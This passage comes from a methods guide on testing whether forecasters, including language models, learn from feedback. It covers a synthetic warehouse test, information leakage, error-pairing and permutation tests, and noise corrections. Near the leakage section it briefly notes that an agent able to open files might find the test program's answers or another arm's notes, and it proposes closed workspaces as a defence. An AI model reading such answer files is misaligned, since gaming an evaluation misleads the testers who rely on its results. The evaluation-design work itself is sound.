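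Simple forecasters help in interpreting the model's results. The table shows their expected errors across many warehouses.

| Reference forecaster | Mean squared error at the 25th forecast | Average product of the last two errors |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the manager's figure | 3,800 | +3,700 |
| Always subtracts 60 | 200 | +100 |
| Subtracts the latest overstatement | 200 | −100 |
| Subtracts the average overstatement so far | 104.2 | 0 |
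| Ideal learner | 104.0 | 0 |

No forecaster can expect to do better than 100, the variance of the individual overstatements around b. The second and third forecasters are equally accurate, but one never adjusts its correction and the other adjusts it too much, by the whole of its latest error. The running average does almost as well as the ideal learner, so a good result doesn't show that a model follows Bayes' rule exactly.

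A model that uses its feedback ideally should have a mean squared error at the last forecast of 104 with true feedback, 200 with no feedback and 296 with shuffled feedback. Shuffled feedback increases the error because the model learns the wrong manager's bias. A model that ignores the answers and always subtracts 60 should score 200 in all three arms. The summary arm gives the number of past shipments and their average overstatement, which are enough to calculate the ideal estimate, so any difference in results between this arm and the full-record arm comes from how the model processes the information.

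This comparison depends on disclosure, which fixes the prior and how likely each answer is. Without it, the tester would have to try several priors, as at the weather station. In a test with invented proteins, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026, *From Prompts to Posteriors*) also gave the models all the relevant distributions. They let the models choose experiments, then calculated what an ideal reasoner would have believed after seeing the same results. Disclosure has to be complete. In the film-rating test, the models saw only the average ratings from each type of user, while the Bayesian reference used the full distributions, so Samanta and colleagues expected some gap even for a good model.

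Telling the model the distributions and that managers exaggerate can also make the test too easy. In the simpler of Filbry and colleagues' protein tests, reasoning models came close to the exact answer. In the harder one, Gemini 2.5 Pro (a model from 2025) matched the ideal reasoner once it could run code. A capable model may treat the warehouse test as an averaging exercise and get it right every time, which would show that it can use feedback when someone has set up the problem for it. A second run of the same sequences without this information would test whether it notices the bias. In that run, the ideal learner is only an upper bound on the model's expected performance.

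The 40 sequences contain 1,000 forecasts but only 40 independent draws of b. If one manager overstates by 75 on average, a model that always subtracts 60 will have an average error of about −15 over all 25 shipments. A 26th shipment from the same warehouse would add little evidence compared with a shipment from another warehouse. The tester should therefore reduce each sequence to one result and treat the 40 results as the sample when calculating uncertainty, as the next section does. Similarly, the 40 protein runs in Filbry and colleagues' study came from only five invented worlds, so runs in the same world were not fully independent.

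### Order, length and repeated runs

Putting the questions in random order keeps their difficulty from rising or falling systematically over a sequence. Each arm should use the same order, so that the tester can compare the arms' results within each sequence. *Computational mechanisms of belief updating in relation to psychotic-like experiences* used a similar design in an online task, where people guessed the position of a hidden helicopter from the bags it dropped and everyone saw the same drops. With real events, the tester can choose the questions at random, but their dates largely determine the order.

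Changing the order of the history can also show whether a model gives some answers more weight because of their position. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025) showed people and models the same kind of history in its original order, shuffled and backward. In the warehouse test, the ideal estimate depends only on the sum of the overstatements, so reversing the list of past shipments should not change the next forecast.

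Twenty-five forecasts are enough to show whether a model learns the manager's bias, since the ideal learner's mean squared error falls from 200 to 104 over that many forecasts. They may be too few to show whether its learning gets worse over time. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B revised its beliefs by about the right amount early in a series of games but by too little later. *Age differences in learning emerge from an insufficient representation of uncertainty* used a version of the helicopter task with two blocks of 200 trials, and it would be useful to add a few sequences of that length.

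Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. Running each sequence several times shows how much this variation affects the results, but the tester should average the repeated runs rather than count them as extra sequences. *OPERA* used five random seeds for its simulator, which kept the simulator's randomness separate from the randomness in the models' answers.

### Keeping future information out

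In a test with real events, a model that already knows an answer will make a small error whatever feedback it receives. This can hide persistent errors and make useful feedback look useless, because the model does just as well without it. Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not reliably solve the problem. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models the same economic figures under a past date and a future date, and told them to use no other information from after an earlier cutoff. The two sets of forecasts should have matched, but none of the models passed.

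Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) say in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that stated training cutoffs are only a guideline. It is safer to use events from after the model's release date. Testers can also check directly what a model remembers. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up. The model put the probability of "up" at about 99.99% for Kodak on July 29, 2020, when the price soared after news of a government loan. Its tendency to claim knowledge of price moves fell almost to zero for dates after its training cutoff.

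Search tools can also leak outcomes. Web pages change without changing their dates, and search engines rank old pages using what became important later. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the events, using date filters, the results nearly gave away the outcome for up to 92% of the questions. They therefore saved the search results while the questions were still open and gave every model the same copy.

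The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can rule out yes, because nobody could have confirmed a yes until 2026, when she would have turned 100. They recommend using only questions for which the tester could already have confirmed any possible answer. In a test with feedback, the answer to one question can also reveal the answer to another. For example, someone who learns who won an election also knows who won the primary of the winner's party. Tao and colleagues' rule of at most one question per event reduces this risk.

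Synthetic tests avoid most of these problems, but an agent that can open files might find the program's answers, or notes from another arm of the experiment. Each run should start with an empty memory, as in one of Jiang and colleagues' conditions, and take place in a closed workspace like the one Goel and colleagues used.

Finally, the tester should register the analysis before seeing any results, because there are many ways to look for persistent error and one of them may show a pattern by chance. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026), a study of models that learn to predict their surroundings, fixed five comparisons between early and late training in advance and widened its margins of error to allow for 20 comparisons in all. For the warehouse test, the tester might choose the difference between true and shuffled feedback over the last ten forecasts as the main result. The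 plan should also give the number of sequences, the formula for the error and the rules for handling missing or unusable answers. For example, if a model refuses to forecast after a large error, leaving out that question could remove the errors the test is meant to detect.

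## Calculating whether errors persist

Once the tester has a record of forecasts and answers, the calculation has four steps.

1. Subtract each forecast from its outcome and keep the sign. Without the sign, a model that misses high and low in turn looks the same as one that always misses high.
2. Pair each forecast with the latest error that the model could already have known when it made the forecast.
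3. Test whether the average error differs from zero.
4. Test whether the earlier error in each pair predicts the later one.

### Pairing each forecast with a known error

If every question resolves before the next forecast, each error can be paired with the next one. This doesn't work when forecasts overlap, as with the two-day price forecasts in the section on ideal errors. Suppose an ideal forecaster predicts a random walk three months ahead at the end of each month, so that each error is the sum of three monthly steps. January's error is the sum of the steps in February, March and April, and February's is the sum of those in March, April and May. The two errors share two of their three steps, so their correlation is 2/3. January's and March's errors share only April's step, so their correlation is 1/3. January's and April's errors share no steps, so their correlation is zero.

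The tester should pair April's forecast with January's error, which becomes known at the end of April. In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) use the same rule to define calibration for a series of forecasts, conditioning only on outcomes available when each forecast was issued. If the questions have different deadlines, the tester has to use the dates to pair each forecast with an error that was already known, and leave out any forecast made before the first answer arrived.

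Correct pairing makes the expected product of the two errors zero, but the pairs still overlap. In the random-walk example, the product for one month has a correlation of 4/9 with the product for the next, so 100 such pairs carry only as much information as about 47 independent ones. To avoid this overlap, Diebold and Lopez describe splitting the errors into three series (January, April, July and so on, then the series starting in February and in March), so that no two errors in a series overlap. Each series is tested at a third of the chosen significance level, and the forecaster fails if any of the three series fails. This test is cautious, and using only one of the series avoids the caution but discards two-thirds of the data.

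### An example with ten forecasts

Suppose a model says 70% ten times in a row and hears each answer before the next forecast.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Product with previous error | | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.49 | +0.49 | +0.49 | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.49 | +0.49 |

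The same formula, which Lai, Gross and Shen (2011) discuss in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, works for both the mean error and the correlation. The tester multiplies each error by a weight chosen before the answer was known, adds up the results, and divides the total by the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) × weight², where p is the stated probability. If the stated probabilities are correct, the ratio z approaches a standard normal distribution as the number of forecasts grows. A z above about 1.96 or below about −1.96 is then significant at the 5% level.

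For the mean error, every weight is 1. The errors add up to −4.0, and the square root of 10 × 0.21 is 1.45, so z = −2.76. For the correlation, each error's weight is the previous error, and the nine products add up to 1.91. The squares of the nine previous errors, each multiplied by 0.21, add up to 0.67. The square root of 0.67 is 0.82, so z = 2.33.

The model fails both tests, but the ordinary autocorrelation of its errors is 0.15, which is not unusual for ten observations. This calculation subtracts the average error, −0.4, from each error before multiplying, which turns the errors into +0.7 and −0.3. The adjacent products then add up to 0.31, which is divided by the sum of the squares, 2.1. The other 1.60 of the original 1.91 came from the bias. So the two significant results largely reflect the same finding, that the answer is yes much less often than 70% of the time and the model hasn't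 adjusted.

Ten forecasts are too few to rely on the normal distribution. Instead, a computer can go through all 1,024 possible sequences of answers and add up the probabilities of those with a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the chance of a yes were 70% each time, three or fewer yeses would occur 1.1% of the time, whereas the normal distribution gives 0.3%. For the correlation, the exact chance of a z at least this high is 0.9%, and the normal distribution gives 1.0%. The tester could not have known in advance that the approximation would be good for the correlation and poor for the number of yeses.

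When there are too many sequences to list, the tester can draw thousands of sets of answers at random from the stated probabilities and count how often z is at least as extreme as the observed value. This simulation keeps the forecasts fixed, although a model that had heard different answers might have made different forecasts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against normal approximations for language model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, partly because questions and model outputs are often correlated.

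### How a constant bias can escape detection

The choice between raw and mean-adjusted errors matters even more when the tester combines sequences. In the warehouse test from the previous section, a model that always subtracts 60 tends to err in one direction in each warehouse, and the direction depends on whether that warehouse's manager overstates by more or less than 60. The errors average about zero across all the warehouses, so the model passes the mean-error test. It also passes if the tester calculates the ordinary autocorrelation within each warehouse, because that calculation subtracts the warehouse's mean error, which is the bias the model failed to correct.

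It is detectable in the raw products, which average +100. That is half of the model's mean squared error, equivalent to a correlation of 0.5. With the 40 warehouses as the sample, this average would have a standard error of about 23, so it would be clearly different from zero.

Something similar happened in the simulated markets of Henning and colleagues. They ran a t-test on each trader's mean error, then regressed each error on the one before, which in effect subtracts the mean. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, overestimated the next price by 2.41 on average for an asset worth 14. It did worst on the mean-error test but had the highest share of traders with no significant result on the autocorrelation test, where Henning and colleagues wrote that it appeared the most rational. A forecaster that is wrong by a similar amount every time can easily pass the autocorrelation test.

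### Regression and tests of several lags

A regression can estimate the bias and the carry-over from one error to the next together:

error = a + c × latest known error + remainder.

For an efficient forecaster, both a and c should be zero. In the ten-forecast example, the estimates are a = −0.42 and c = 0.17, so most of the problem is in the constant. If the tester leaves out the constant, c rises to 0.60 because it then includes the effect of the bias. Reporting c alone could therefore mislead in either direction. A joint test of whether a and c are both zero checks for both bias and serial correlation within a sequence.

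The tester can add any other information that was available to the model when it made the forecast. Adding the forecast itself, for example, would catch Forecaster A from the first section. Adding older errors can reveal a correlation between errors two questions apart, for example when two kinds of question alternate and the model is biased on only one.

Testing each lag separately increases the chance of a false alarm, so economists often use a joint test. Zarnowitz used the Box–Pierce statistic in the form

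Q = n(n + 2) × the sum of r²/(n − k) over the lags tested,

where n is the number of errors and r is their correlation at lag k. If there is no correlation at any lag, Q roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are lags.

Because Q squares the correlations, it does not distinguish persistence from reversal. For the average forecast of inflation three quarters ahead, Zarnowitz could use only lags of four, five and six quarters, since forecasters did not yet know their more recent errors. The correlations were 0.12, −0.20 and −0.41. Q was 11.1, well above the 5% threshold of 7.8, but the strongest correlation was negative. The forecasters had missed a pattern, but they were not repeating the same error. A tester interested in persistence should check the signs of the correlations before interpreting a significant Q.

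### Shuffling the errors and resampling the sequences

A permutation test needs no formula for the statistic's distribution. The tester shuffles the errors many times, recalculates the statistic each time and finds the share of shuffles in which it is at least as large as in the real order. In the ten-forecast example, there are 120 ways to arrange three yeses and seven noes. In 34 of them, or 28%, the adjacent products add up to 1.91 or more, so the order of the errors was unremarkable. Shuffling leaves the average error unchanged, so this test cannot detect a constant bias and has to be used alongside the mean-error test.

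Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, prove that for yes-or-no results with a constant chance of success, only permutation tests have exactly the stated rate of false alarms. When they analyze a set of sequences, they shuffle each one separately. Shuffling errors across sequences would spread one sequence's bias over the others, so the test would detect differences between sequences as well as patterns within them.

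Shuffling assumes that every order of the errors is equally likely, which may not hold when a model's confidence varies. If its forecasts are 50% for a while and then 95%, large errors will come before small ones even if their signs are unpredictable. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) shows that the usual permutation test of autocorrelation can be wrong even in large samples if the errors are uncorrelated but depend on each other in some other way. The remedy is to studentize the correlation, dividing it by an estimate of its standard error, in the real data and in every shuffle. *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* (2024) extends this to regressions with several predictors. In its simulations, the rate of false alarms was close to the intended one with as few as 50 observations, though more were needed when extreme values were common.

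For several sequences, the tester can use the bootstrap, resampling whole sequences instead of single errors. In the warehouse test, this means drawing 40 warehouses at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and recalculating the average product. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval. Keeping each warehouse's 25 errors together preserves any dependence among them. However, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* also found that bootstrap intervals perform poorly in small evaluations. As a check in a synthetic test, the tester can run the ideal learner on thousands of new sets of 40 warehouses and count how often its average product is at least as large as the model's.

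### How many forecasts the test needs

If there is no correlation, an estimate from n independent pairs has a standard error of about 1/√n. A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation whose true value is about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the threshold, plus 0.84 for the 80%). For a correlation of 0.2, that requires about (2.8/0.2)² = 196 pairs.

| True correlation | Pairs needed for an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detection with 42 pairs |
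|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 784 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 196 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 87 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 31 | 90% |

A short record can make a biased forecaster look rational. Zarnowitz's data covered 42 surveys, but most of the individual forecasters answered far fewer. Zarnowitz tested for bias by checking whether outcomes matched forecasts on average and moved one for one with them. Among forecasters with 12 to 19 surveys, 17% of the inflation forecasts failed the test at the 5% level, compared with 76% among those with 20 or more. For gross national product in current dollars, the figures were 2% and 20%. Both groups' forecasts were spread about equally over the period, so the difference did not come from the years they covered.

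With real events, 196 independent pairs may take years to collect, and the tester may be tempted to check the results as they arrive and stop once they are significant. Each check is another chance to cross the threshold, so false alarms become more likely. Arnold and colleagues avoid this problem with e-values, which work like a bet against the forecaster. The bet starts with a value of 1, and its expected value never rises above 1 if the forecaster's probabilities are correct. The tester can check at any time and reject those probabilities at the 5% level if the bet's value ever reaches 20.

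For the model that forecasts 70%, the tester might bet in advance that the true chance is 50%. Each yes multiplies the bet by 0.5/0.7 and each no by 0.5/0.3. After the ten answers, the bet stands at 13.0, which is not enough. One more no would raise it to 21.7. To bet on persistence rather than a fixed bias, the tester could choose the alternative probability before each question based on the model's last known error.

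Testing many sequences separately creates a similar problem. Ritzwoller and Romano point out that ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. To identify which subjects a model fails to learn on, a tester must set a stricter threshold for each test.

### The bias in short sequences

A more intuitive approach might be to calculate how often the model is wrong right after an error, but this estimate is biased in short sequences. In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) illustrate the bias with three flips of a fair coin. For each possible sequence, they calculate the share of heads among the flips that come right after heads.

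| Sequence | Flips that follow heads | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT or TTH | none | |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Six sequences have at least one flip that follows a head, and all six are equally likely. The share of those flips that are heads averages 5/12 across the six sequences, not 1/2, even though the flips are independent and four of the eight in the middle column are heads. The bias comes from giving each sequence the same weight. HHH has two flips that follow a head, both heads, but it counts no more than HTT, which has only one, a tail.

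The bias gets worse for longer streaks. Over 100 shots, a basketball player who always has a 50% chance of scoring would be expected to do 8 percentage points worse after three hits in a row than after three misses. In a 1985 experiment, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky had 26 college players take up to 100 shots each. The players scored on 49% of shots after three hits and 45% after three misses, and the researchers concluded that there was no "hot hand". Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias player by player and found a statistically significant average advantage of 13 points after hits. Ritzwoller and Romano accept the correction but found that the evidence came mainly from one player, who made 16 shots in a row right after missing 15 of 18. They also concluded that the experiment was too small to detect realistic levels of streakiness.

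The ordinary autocorrelation of a forecaster's errors has a related bias. If every order of the errors is equally likely, its expected value for n forecasts is −1/n, because subtracting the mean makes the errors sum to zero, so when one is above average, the others must average slightly below. For a warehouse with 25 forecasts, that is −0.04. Averaging over 40 warehouses reduces the random variation to about 0.03 but does not reduce the bias, so a model with uncorrelated errors would seem to overcorrect slightly. Permutation tests avoid this problem because the shuffled sequences have the same bias, and the raw products avoid it because they are calculated without subtracting the mean.

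### What to report

The basic results are the average signed error, the average raw product and the ordinary autocorrelation, each with a margin of error based on the number of independent sequences. The tester should also report how many pairs went into each figure, which lags they tested and which forecasts had no known error to pair with. A nonsignificant correlation means little without its margin of error, since an estimate of 0.05 from 42 pairs is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.35.

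The report should also give the size of the errors, because errors can be uncorrelated and still large. In the warehouse test, a model might learn each manager's bias perfectly well but add a random number with a standard deviation of 20 to every forecast. Its errors would show no persistence, but its mean squared error at the last forecast would be about 504 instead of 104. The mean squared error at each position in the sequence shows whether the model improves and how quickly. The next table gives these values for a model that uses its feedback ideally, in three of the comparison arms.

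| Forecast | True feedback | No feedback | Shuffled feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 5th | 120 | 200 | 280 |
| 10th | 110 | 200 | 290 |
| 25th | 104 | 200 | 296 |

The ideal learner improves mostly in the first five forecasts. An average over the whole sequence would mix expected early errors with unexpected later ones.

The tester should also report the difference in mean squared error between the arms. Over the last ten forecasts, the ideal learner's error is 190 higher with shuffled feedback than with true feedback. The tester can calculate this difference for each of the 40 warehouses and use the 40 values to estimate the uncertainty in their average. To test the difference without assuming a normal distribution, the tester randomly swaps the labels "true" and "shuffled" within each warehouse, thousands of times, and counts how often the average difference is at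 least as large as the observed one.

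## Ruling out other causes of correlated and uncorrelated errors

A significant correlation between errors can have causes other than a failure to learn. One event may have decided several questions, or the world may have changed, so that even a forecaster who uses every answer well makes a run of similar errors. Errors can also show no visible pattern when the forecaster learns nothing.

### One event that decides many questions

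Suppose an agent gives 50% to each of ten questions about next year's government policy, and a single election will decide them all. If the election is even, the forecasts are calibrated, but the errors will be either all +0.5 or all −0.5. The z formula from the previous section treats them as ten independent results and gives 3.16 or −3.16, so the agent fails the mean-error test whoever wins. A common shock can also make a bad forecaster look good. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who, in 2023, picks a winner of the next US presidential election, bases every forecast about 2025 on that guess, and gets an excellent score half the time.

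A common shock shows up as a cluster of errors in one direction, all from questions about the same event. Pairing each forecast only with errors that were already known removes much of the resulting correlation. But the errors in the cluster still amount to one observation, so the tester should group them when calculating uncertainty. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) grouped forecasts similarly in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*. In one analysis, they grouped 4,897 forecasts from four models by question, which left 1,264 clusters.

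The tester can also ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a tax cut if the challenger wins. Scoring only the forecasts that assumed the actual winner removes the surprise of the election from the errors. That surprise can explain correlated errors only in forecasts made before the agent learns the result. If the agent hears who won and still forecasts next month's questions as if the other side had, it has failed to use the feedback.

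### A world that changes after the feedback

In the warehouse test, suppose a manager overstates shipments by 60 crates on average, and a new manager who overstates them by 90 takes over after the 12th shipment. The answers about the first manager are now misleading. The table shows the expected error of three forecasters under the new manager, assuming that the first 12 overstatements averaged exactly 60.

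| Forecaster | First shipment | After 12 more answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always subtracts 60 | −30 | −30 |
| Learns from all the answers, unaware of the change | −30 | −15.6 |
| Knows about the change and starts again | −30 | −2.3 |

The second forecaster's errors persist even though it uses every answer, so it can be faulted for not noticing the change but not for ignoring feedback. In a synthetic test, the tester can replace the manager in only some warehouses, then check whether the errors jump when the manager changes and shrink afterward.

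With real events, the tester needs evidence of the change from outside the record of errors. Vyborov (2026), a developer of a system of seven forecasting agents, describes an automatic alert for such changes. The system records how often forecasts based on each assumption turn out well. One assumption, that US drug reviewers had found no new safety problem with an injectable drug, served as reliable background for 117 forecasts before its recent confidence score fell to 0.22. A fall like this may mean that the world has changed, but the system tracks 56,347 assumptions, and some will score poorly for a while by chance.

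### Forecasts that avoid the costlier error

A forecaster may bias its forecasts on purpose. Suppose a warehouse loses $3 for every crate a forecast is above the audited count, because it has promised goods it doesn't have, and $1 for every crate the forecast is below it. The forecast with the lowest expected loss then has a 25% chance of being too high. If the uncertainty has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 crates, this forecast is 6.7 crates below the expected count, so the errors average +6.7 crates no matter how much feedback the forecaster gets.

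Whether such errors are serially correlated depends on whether the uncertainty changes over time. Patton and Timmermann (2005), in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*, prove that if the spread and shape of the possible outcomes around their expected value stay constant, the best one-step-ahead forecasts have serially uncorrelated errors, whatever each error costs. They use the ordinary correlation, which subtracts the constant bias. If the spread changes, the best amount of bias changes with it, as *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* explains. In the warehouse, if long stretches with a standard deviation of 10 crates alternate with equally long ones at 40, the best forecasts are too low by an average of 6.7 crates when the standard deviation is 10 and 27 crates when it is 40. Successive errors then have a correlation of about 0.11, even though the forecasts are the best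 possible.

The US Federal Reserve underpredicted inflation for a long period before Paul Volcker became its chair and overpredicted it afterward. *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts* attributes these errors to the bank's preferences. It infers that the bank considered inflation above its target worse than inflation below it in the later period, and the reverse in the earlier one. This is weaker evidence than a stated policy would be, because the paper infers the preferences from the same forecasts whose rationality is in question.

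When the tester knows the costs, Patton and Timmermann's method checks the forecasts directly by replacing each error with the amount by which a slightly higher forecast would have changed the cost. In the warehouse, that is +3 if the forecast was too high and −1 if it was too low. For the best forecasts, these values average zero and can't be predicted from anything the forecaster knew beforehand, even when the spread changes.

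For an AI system, it is simpler to ask for the expected count or the probability first and for a decision afterward. The prompt should name a proper scoring rule and leave out any mention of consequences. This may not remove habits from training, however. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same model with five different proper scores as rewards, and the average calibration error still ranged from 4 to 10 percentage points. (The main comparison used one training run per reward, so some of this difference may be due to chance.)

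### Ambiguous and late answers

Suppose a question asks whether an agency will publish a report by Friday, and the agency posts a draft on Friday and the final version on Monday. If the person who resolves such questions always counts drafts as a no, an agent that counts them as a yes will make a series of negative errors. The early errors are excusable, but the agent can learn the resolver's habit from the answers, as it could learn a manager's bias. The errors remain excusable for longer if the resolver is inconsistent, or if the tester scored the agent against a different answer from the one it was given.

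The second problem is easy to create by accident because records change, as Zarnowitz found with economic statistics. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998–2001. Many databases no longer contain the original figures. The tester should save each answer exactly as the agent received it, with the date. Two people can independently resolve each ambiguous question without seeing the forecasts, and the tester can repeat the analysis without the questions on which they disagree. Turtel and colleagues left out questions that they could not resolve unambiguously.

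Late answers can also make the feedback unrepresentative. Suppose an agent gives a 30% probability to each of 100 events happening within 90 days, and 30 of them happen, spread evenly over the period. After 45 days, 15 questions have resolved, all of them yes, and each has an error of +0.7. The 70 questions that resolve no do so only on the last day. A tester who checked the record halfway through would conclude that a calibrated agent's forecasts were far too low. To avoid this, the tester should wait until every deadline in a group of questions has passed, and should tell the agent which questions are still open so that it doesn't make the same mistake.

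### Blocks of hard questions

Suppose a calibrated forecaster answers a long block of easy questions, giving 95% to the likelier answer each time, and then an equally long block of hard ones, giving 60%. It gets 5% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones wrong, and its Brier score rises from 0.05 to 0.24. Because the misses cluster in the hard block, a tester who records only right and wrong will find a correlation of about 0.18 between neighboring results, which looks like a failure to recover from mistakes.

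The signed errors are uncorrelated, though. After an error of −0.6 on a hard question, the next error is +0.4 with a probability of 60% and −0.6 with a probability of 40%, which averages zero. *IID Time Series Testing* (2022) recommends testing a series and its absolute values separately, because the series can be uncorrelated even when its absolute values are correlated. A pattern in the size of the errors but not in their direction suggests that difficulty varied. Difficulty alone can't explain signed errors that average well above or below zero across a hard block.

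Difficulty blocks can nevertheless cause false alarms. The usual threshold for a significant correlation assumes that every error has the same variance. With the two blocks above, a test at the 5% level would report a correlation about 10% of the time when there is none. Dalla, Giraitis and Phillips (2020), in *Robust Tests for White Noise and Cross-Correlation*, found that standard tests often report spurious serial correlation in real data for reasons like this. They recommend a statistic that the statistician Taylor proposed in 1984:

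t = sum of the products of adjacent errors / √(sum of the squares of those products),

where each error has the mean subtracted. Because the denominator uses the products themselves, it grows when a few large errors dominate the sum. The z formula for probabilities in the previous section already allows for changes in difficulty, since it uses p(1 − p) for each question.

### Random noise in the answers

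Variation in a model's answers to the same prompt can hide persistent errors. Suppose each error has a part that carries over unchanged from question to question, with variance 1, and a random part that is new each time, with variance 3. The covariance between successive errors is 1, because only the first part contributes to it, but the variance of each error is 4, because both parts contribute. The correlation is therefore only 0.25, even though the model repeats its underlying mistake in full.

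If the random part comes from the model's answers, the tester can ask each question k times and average the answers, which reduces the variance of the noise to 3/k.

| Answers averaged | Correlation of successive errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.91 |

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report on an AI forecasting system, found that the gains in accuracy from averaging diminish after a handful of forecasts, and used ten per question. The tester should generate all the repeated answers from the same history and keep the extra ones out of the record that the model sees later, so that their noise can't affect its next forecast.

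Averaging can also show how much of an inconsistency is systematic. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search. The Brier score fell by 7%, while the squared inconsistency between forecasts of an event and of its opposite fell by 76%. If the inconsistency had been pure noise, averaging ten runs should have reduced it by 90%, so roughly 15% of the original amount was probably systematic.

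Models vary a good deal in how noisy they are. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) reports two runs of a small, older model on the same questions. The forecasts moved by 6 percentage points on average and 12% of them flipped, even though each was the median of five answers. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports much greater stability. When a model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, about 96% of the variance came from differences between the responses and little from repetition. However, this figure compares the noise with the variation between cases, not with the persistent error. If the cases account for a variance of 96, the noise for 4 and the persistent error for 1, the errors have a correlation of only 0.2.

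For yes-or-no questions, averaging repeated answers helps less, because most of the randomness is in the outcomes. Suppose a model's bias varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and its answer noise has the same standard deviation. With an outcome variance of 0.24, removing all the answer noise would raise the correlation only from 0.038 to 0.040, so the tester needs more questions instead.

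Vyborov classifies between 93.5% and 99.7% of the seven agents' error as noise rather than bias and concludes that correcting bias would help little. But bias usually accounts for a small share of the squared error in yes-or-no forecasts. Forecaster B from the first section never learned anything, yet bias accounted for only 14% of its Brier score. A constant bias of 10 percentage points would account for about 5% of the agents' average score of 0.194.

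Economists' second remedy is to ask for the same quantity twice and use one answer as an instrument for the other, meaning a variable related to the true quantity but not to the noise in the other answer. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) apply this method in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, and Healy (2026) summarizes it in lecture notes. In the example with variances of 1 and 3, regressing the next error on the current one gives a slope of 0.25. Dividing the covariance between the next error and the second answer's error by the covariance between the two answers' errors gives the correct slope of 1, because both covariances are 1. This corrects for noise in the answers but not for noise in the outcome, which enters both answers' errors.

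### Noise in stated beliefs

When the test concerns revisions of a single forecast, noise alone can create a negative correlation between a forecast and its next revision. Suppose a model's underlying estimate of an event's probability stays at 60%, but its stated forecasts vary randomly around that figure. If the first forecast is 65%, the next will be 60% on average, which looks like a downward revision of 5 points. If the first is 55%, the next will tend to look like an upward revision.

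*Martingale Score* regresses the change in a belief on the belief itself, so a rational agent should have a slope of zero. With independent noise in each measurement, the slope is instead

−(variance of the noise) / (variance of the beliefs + variance of the noise).

If beliefs vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the slope is −0.2, so a rational agent appears to overreact to news. The original score does not correct for this, but the paper's main finding was positive slopes, which this kind of noise would tend to hide.

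Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, correct the slope by using an earlier belief as the instrument. Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be three successive stated beliefs. The corrected slope is

covariance of (b₃ − b₂) with b₁ / covariance of b₂ with b₁.

The noise in b₁ does not appear in b₂ or b₃, so it can't make b₁ correlate with the change from b₂ to b₃. For a rational agent, the numerator is zero. The denominator measures how closely b₁ tracks b₂, and dividing by it puts the result on the same scale as the original slope.

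Akke and colleagues tested a correction for noise on 300 simulated runs of a perfectly Bayesian agent with noise added to its beliefs. The original method gave a slope of −0.035, which wrongly suggested overreaction, and the corrected method gave 0.002, which was not significantly different from zero. When they applied the correction to five language models that were choosing chemistry and biology experiments, the slopes stayed negative, so noise did not explain the models' apparent overreaction. The corrected method needs at least three beliefs and noise that is independent from one belief to the next. The noise is not independent if another model reads the beliefs from the reasoning and always misreads the same phrase.

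Nordhaus's test of successive revisions has the same weakness. Noise that makes the middle of three forecasts too high raises the first revision and lowers the second. A model that reacts slowly to news might have revisions with a true covariance of 0.01, but noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in each forecast would cancel this exactly, and the model would pass the test.

### Passing without learning

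A model that has memorized the answers makes almost no errors to repeat. To detect memorization, Bhaskara and colleagues asked models whether they recognized a past event, what its outcome was and which specific facts they remembered. The tester should check the recalled outcome against the real one, because models also misremember. In that study, forecasts were worse when a model had recalled the wrong outcome for similar past questions, although this doesn't show that the false memories caused the errors. Testers can also hide the names in a task. Akke and colleagues ran each task with the real chemical names where possible, with generic labels and with no mention of chemistry. They dropped one dataset from the main results because the models seemed to have memorized it.

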